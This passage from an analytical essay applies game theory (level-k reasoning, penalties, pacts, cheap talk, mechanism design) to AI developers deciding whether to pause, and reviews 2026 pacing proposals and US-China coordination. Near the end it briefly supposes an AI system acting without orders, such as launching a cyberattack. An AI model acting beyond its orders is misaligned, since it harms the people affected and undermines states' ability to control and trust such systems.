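The mistake does no harm until the observer considers offering an assurance, such as a pause that its rivals can verify. Suppose the observer's own cost is above 0.20, so that it would pause anyway. Its expected loss is 1.05 × 0.15 = 0.158 without an assurance and 1.05 × 0.05 = 0.053 with one, so a fully credible assurance is worth 0.105, but the observer thinks it is worth nothing. If verification cost 0.06, the observer would not offer the assurance, would be 0.045 worse off on average, and would never see how an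 assured rival behaves.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, find a similar kind of false belief behind the problem that the Lucas critique describes in economics. A pattern in past data may stop holding when a government changes its policy, because people respond to the change. A forecast based on how developers behave without assurance can fail in the same way once someone assures them.

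A few trials might not correct the observer either. Suppose it assures half of its rivals and sees 5% of them race, compared with 15% of the rest. If it still assumes that every rival is at level 1, it will estimate that 10% of developers are hostile, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. It would still see no benefit in assurance and would stop offering it. To learn from the trial, it has to notice that its model fits neither group and consider a different one.

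### Observations that could separate them

An observer willing to consider both explanations could compare assured rivals with unassured ones. But if it assured rivals at random, it would typically need to watch about 59 of them before the evidence favoured fear by 20 to 1. It is much more efficient to assure rivals that have already raced and see whether they then pause. If hostility explained the record, none of them would. If fear explained it, two-thirds would in the example, so there is a 96% chance that at least one of three would pause. A single pause would rule out hostility, provided the rival's cost had stayed the same and neither of its decisions was a mistake.

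Internal documents could also help distinguish a hostile developer from a fearful one. A hostile developer's own estimates would show a very low cost of racing, while a fearful one's plans would mention the chance that a rival races.

All of this depends on rivals believing the assurance, and even a long record of restraint may not convince them. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows how a good record can fail. In Vong's example, a patient firm can earn almost 2 per period if customers think it might be committed to high quality. Suppose high quality produces good results 80% of the time and low quality 60% (both figures are invented). If customers expect a committed firm to do even slightly better than 80%, they don't attribute a good record to commitment, and the most the firm can earn falls to 1.

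This result depends on a very long record. If customers expect 81% from a committed firm, it takes more than 2,000 outcomes to halve the odds that the firm is committed rather than an ordinary firm currently providing high quality. Over a handful of AI releases, only a larger misjudgement would matter, such as rivals assuming that a developer paused because its model wasn't ready. Vong also shows that reputation still works if observers consider some form of commitment that fits the record.

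AI governance offers few chances to make these comparisons. Major decisions to pause or release are rare, so observers may never see the same rival decide both before and after a credible assurance. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) reports that even in laboratory games, two observations per subject are too few to recover subjects' underlying beliefs when the subjects are also learning.

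The players and their AI models also change. A company that raced last year and pauses this year may have new leadership, or a model that is more dangerous to release. Its pause doesn't show that it was afraid last year, because it may now have more to lose by racing. Esponda and Pouzo's convergence results assume that the same decision recurs many times, so they give little reason to expect convergence here.

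Developers also choose much of what outsiders see. Suppose they announce every pause, but half of their hasty releases never become public. A true racing rate of 15% then appears as about 8%. An observer that treats the public record as complete, and still thinks its rivals are at level 1, will estimate the hostile share at about 8%. That is closer to the true 5% than its earlier estimate, but the observer now also underestimates how often its rivals race.

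## Designing agreements that depend less on others' reasoning

If developers get few chances to correct their beliefs about one another, a policymaker may do better to change the game than to wait for them to learn. When pausing is a developer's best response to every plausible value of P, the probability that its rival races, its best choice no longer depends on how many steps anyone reasons.

### A penalty on racing

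Suppose a government imposes a penalty f on any developer that races. In the pause game, a developer then races if its cost is below 0.05 − f + P, where P is the probability it assigns to its rival racing. At f = 0.10, even a developer that is certain its rival will race pauses if its own cost is above 0.95. P is therefore at most 0.95, so developers with costs above 0.90 pause too, and after 20 rounds of this reasoning no developer races, whatever its cost. The penalty thus changes the equilibrium from a certain race to no race.

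Players who reason only a few steps respond very differently. The table gives the percentage of developers that race. Level-0 developers always race under a fearful anchor and never race under a calm one.

| Penalty f | Equilibrium | Level 1, fearful | Level 2, fearful | Level 3, fearful | Level 3, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
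| 0.06 | 0 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 55 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a calm anchor, only 15% of level-3 developers race even without a penalty, so the equilibrium overstates the danger. If the anchor is fearful, a penalty of 0.10 lowers racing by only 5 percentage points per step of reasoning, and 85% of level-3 developers still race. The equilibrium therefore overstates how much the penalty reduces racing in that case. Restraint becomes dominant for every type only when the penalty f reaches 1.05.

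A penalty that large can hurt developers that paused if the government makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of early releases but also wrongly penalises 5% of developers that paused. The fine then has to be 1.40 to produce a net deterrent of 1.05, and a developer that always pauses loses 0.07 on average. For a net deterrent of 0.10, that loss would be less than 0.01.

Compensation can achieve the same result with a much smaller penalty. If a fund pays g to any developer that pauses while its rival races, a developer races only if its cost is below 0.05 − f + (1 − g)P, so P affects its choice less. With g = 0.5 and f = 0.10, the share of fearful level-3 developers that race drops from 85% to about 4%. With g = 1, a penalty of 0.05 makes pausing dominant for everyone. A company might accept a share of the winner's revenue as compensation, but it is hard to see what would compensate a state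 for losing a military lead.

### What mechanism designers have proved

Mechanism design is the part of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would produce it. Classic designs assume that the designer knows what the players believe about one another. In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris (2005) asked what a designer can achieve without that knowledge. Their benchmark is an ex post equilibrium, in which no player would want to change its action even after learning everyone's private information, as long as the others follow their plans.

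Bergemann and Morris proved that if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of players' private information, rules can achieve it under all possible beliefs only if an ex post equilibrium can also achieve it. This result can fail when the designer would accept several outcomes or payments between players have to balance.

Players in an ex post equilibrium still have to expect the others to follow their plans. When the only private information that affects a player's payoff is its own, as in the pause game, a designer can remove the need for even this belief by asking players to report that information under rules that make honesty a dominant action. The penalty of 1.05 also removes that need, without asking for reports.

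Other economists have designed rules specifically for level-k players. Their test case is trade between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under standard assumptions, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee every trade that would benefit both sides. Terri Kneeland found that a scheme with this guarantee can exist if the traders have level-k beliefs. Vincent Crawford, studying the same problem, pointed out that a designer may be exploiting beliefs that are predictably wrong. Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano required a scheme to produce the same outcome at every level of reasoning, and found that what a designer can then achieve is surprisingly similar to what the standard theory allows.

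In the pause game, a penalty of 0.05 stops all racing if every developer has a calm anchor. If the designer wrongly assumes a calm anchor and the anchor is fearful, the same penalty stops nobody, at any level of reasoning. A penalty that works in both cases must be 21 times as large.

### Pacts, stages and verification

Developers could also bind themselves by secretly signing a pact that commits both to pausing, but only if both sign. If either refuses, they play the pause game as before and nobody learns who signed. A developer with a cost of 0.05 or more earns exactly 0 inside the pact and can never earn more than 0 outside it. Signing is therefore a best response whatever it believes about the rival, even if it is certain that the rival is a committed racer. At least 95% of types have no reason to refuse, so if they all sign, the pact binds both developers at least 90% of the time.

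Joining a real pact has drawbacks, such as having to let inspectors in. If signing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.02, a developer with a cost of 0.5 that is sure there will be a race without the pact should sign if it sees at least a 4% chance that its rival will sign too. If it puts the chance of a race at only 5%, it has less to gain from the pact and needs to see at least a 38% chance that its rival will sign. The developers that fear their rivals least may therefore be the hardest to recruit.

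A party to a pact relies on whatever makes the pact binding instead of on beliefs about how its rival reasons. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, describes four versions. The first relies on public pressure, the second on an agreement among developers, and the third on a single auditor that tests several developers' models. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. A developer in the first version, which is voluntary, still has to guess how its rivals will respond to pressure, while in the fourth it mainly has to guess whether the state will enforce the law.

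A staged pause reduces how much a developer loses if its first guess about its rival is wrong. Suppose a developer with a cost of 0.5 thinks its rival is either a committed racer or a player that pauses until it sees a race. In the one-shot game, the developer needs to be 55% confident that its rival is the second type before it will pause. If the game has ten stages, each with a tenth of the payoffs, and both players see every move, the developer can pause in the first stage and switch to racing for good if its rival races. It then needs only 10% confidence to prefer this to racing throughout.

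Dividing an agreement into stages helps only if the stakes can be divided too. If a few months of uninterrupted progress would give one developer a decisive lead, nearly everything is at stake in the first stage. Players who reason further ahead may also expect a race in the last stage and so start racing earlier.

Verification lets a developer observe its rival's action instead of forecasting it. A developer that knows its rival has paused sets P at 0, and 95% of types then pause. But when both must choose at once, neither can wait for the other, so verification works best with a pact or stages. Faster detection can sometimes make it harder for firms to stop together.

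### Whether talk survives limited reasoning

Promises of restraint in the pause game are cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström showed that even when an arms race would be certain without messages, cheap talk can create an equilibrium in which one is very unlikely. This requires a small enough probability that a player prefers to arm whatever the other does.

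The pause game has an equilibrium of this general kind. Each developer calls itself "tough" or "soft". Those with costs between about 0.06 and 0.50 say "tough", and all others say "soft".

- If both say "tough", both pause, because each now knows that the other isn't a type that always races.
- If the messages differ, both race.
- If both say "soft", those with costs above 0.50 pause and those below 0.06 race.

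Both developers pause 45% of the time in this equilibrium, compared with never when they can't talk. If the gain from racing alone falls from 0.05 to 0.0001 and the other payoffs stay the same, both pause 91% of the time in a similar equilibrium.

This equilibrium requires a developer with a cost of 0.3 to call itself tough and trust that a rival that says the same will pause. Level-k players would not find it if level 0 is honest and trusting. A level-1 developer then promises restraint whatever its cost, so a level-2 developer learns nothing from the promise. Nobody has a reason to sound tough, so the messages never separate the types.

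Talk may help shallow reasoners in a simpler way. If a level-1 developer with a fearful anchor believes its rival's promise, its chance of racing falls from 100% to 5%. Better advice could undo the benefit by teaching the developer to distrust promises. Baliga and Sjöström don't consider this case.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

None of the proposals below discusses depth of reasoning, so the assumptions described here are inferences from what each proposal would need to work.

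On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes their statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not asking for a slowdown now.

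The signatories seem to assume that rivals race largely because they expect others to race. That would make the race a coordination game, in which tools for observing rivals could be enough. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same pressure as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, the tools would also have to include penalties or binding agreements.

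#### Pacing within the United States

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others and called that step the key to verifying any promise about pace. The voluntary part of the plan depends on rivals slowing down once they can check on one another.

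The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Aditya Sinha's column in The New Indian Express points out that none of them named a rate of progress, so the endorsements committed them to nothing. A company that intended to keep racing could have said the same. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each signatory therefore has to trust the others to keep their word.

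Amodei's preferred method depends less on trust. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him arguing for regulating all US frontier companies because that would cover those unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If the penalties exceeded anything a company could lose by falling behind, it would comply regardless of how it thought its rivals reasoned. A smaller penalty might deter only companies that expected others to comply.

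In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Such a law might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter wait limits what Anthropic can lose if no other company follows, much like the first stage of a staged pause.

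Amodei also expects good practices to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practices. This works even if a rival never thinks about Anthropic's reasoning, as long as it notices that it is losing candidates. But it gives a company little reason to adopt a practice that would make it lose its lead.

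#### Capture, antitrust and verification

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because only established companies could afford to comply with the rules. Sinha adds that requiring a certificate for each capability level would freeze the companies' current ranking. He also sees a weakness in this argument, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March and a company rarely captures a regulator that is punishing it. The argument matters beyond fairness, because a rival that believes the cartel charge will treat a call for restraint as a bid for advantage and won't lower its estimate of P. Legislators could answer part of the objection by exempting small companies, and the Frontier Act already bases its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources.

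David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objects that the leading companies need no permission to slow down and that legal liability already gives them a reason to prevent harm. Liability works like the penalty f, but a company that fears its rivals may need a much larger penalty. Sinha replies that liability also comes too late for an irreversible catastrophe.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to pacts. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent a coordinated, verified pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the labs that working with competitors could attract scrutiny. In the pause game, a binding pact depended on almost no beliefs about the rival, but in practice such a pact is an agreement between competitors to hold back a product. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination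 will need government support. A law that applies to every company would make such an agreement unnecessary.

Doubts about verification are harder to answer. Sinha notes that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside a company can see more, but Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they haven't received the full access promised and that a company determined to game its risk reports probably could. If rivals share these doubts, a speed limit won't change what they expect of one another, even if everyone obeys it.

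#### China

The fear that a rival won't stop is strongest between the United States and China. Amodei called it the "hardest dilemma" in an interview covered in Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el "dilema más difícil"* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he considers a global pause unlikely and wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so they have room to slow down. He therefore plans for the possibility that China will keep racing whatever others do.

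A lead could reduce racing in the pause game even if it frightens the rival. Suppose A's lead cuts A's loss when it pauses and B races from 1.05 to 0.30, but raises B's loss when B pauses and A races to 1.80. In equilibrium, A then races 11% of the time and B 24%, whereas both always raced before. With a fearful anchor, A races 19% of the time at level 3 and B 58%. B is certain to race in equilibrium only if its loss rises to about 3.22. But this example treats the lead only as protection against falling behind. In the moratorium game of Roussel and colleagues, a wider lead made the laggard less willing to pause.

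How China interprets the plan also matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese planner who took that remark as an anchor would have a fearful anchor, and would always race in the original pause game.

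Amodei's third step has four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. This staged approach assumes that a rival's conduct at one level is evidence of its conduct at the next. That seems doubtful for the first level, because a state could sincerely reject bioweapons and still race to build the most capable models. A limited pause that both sides could verify would be better evidence.

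The US-China dialogue has started with less ambitious measures. Amodei's second essay welcomes the White House's steps to establish an incident reporting hotline with China. The hotline's value depends on each side believing the other when it reports that an AI system acted without orders. A state that had deliberately launched a cyberattack could also call it an accident, so a message alone might not convince a suspicious rival. Logs of what the system did would give that rival something to check.
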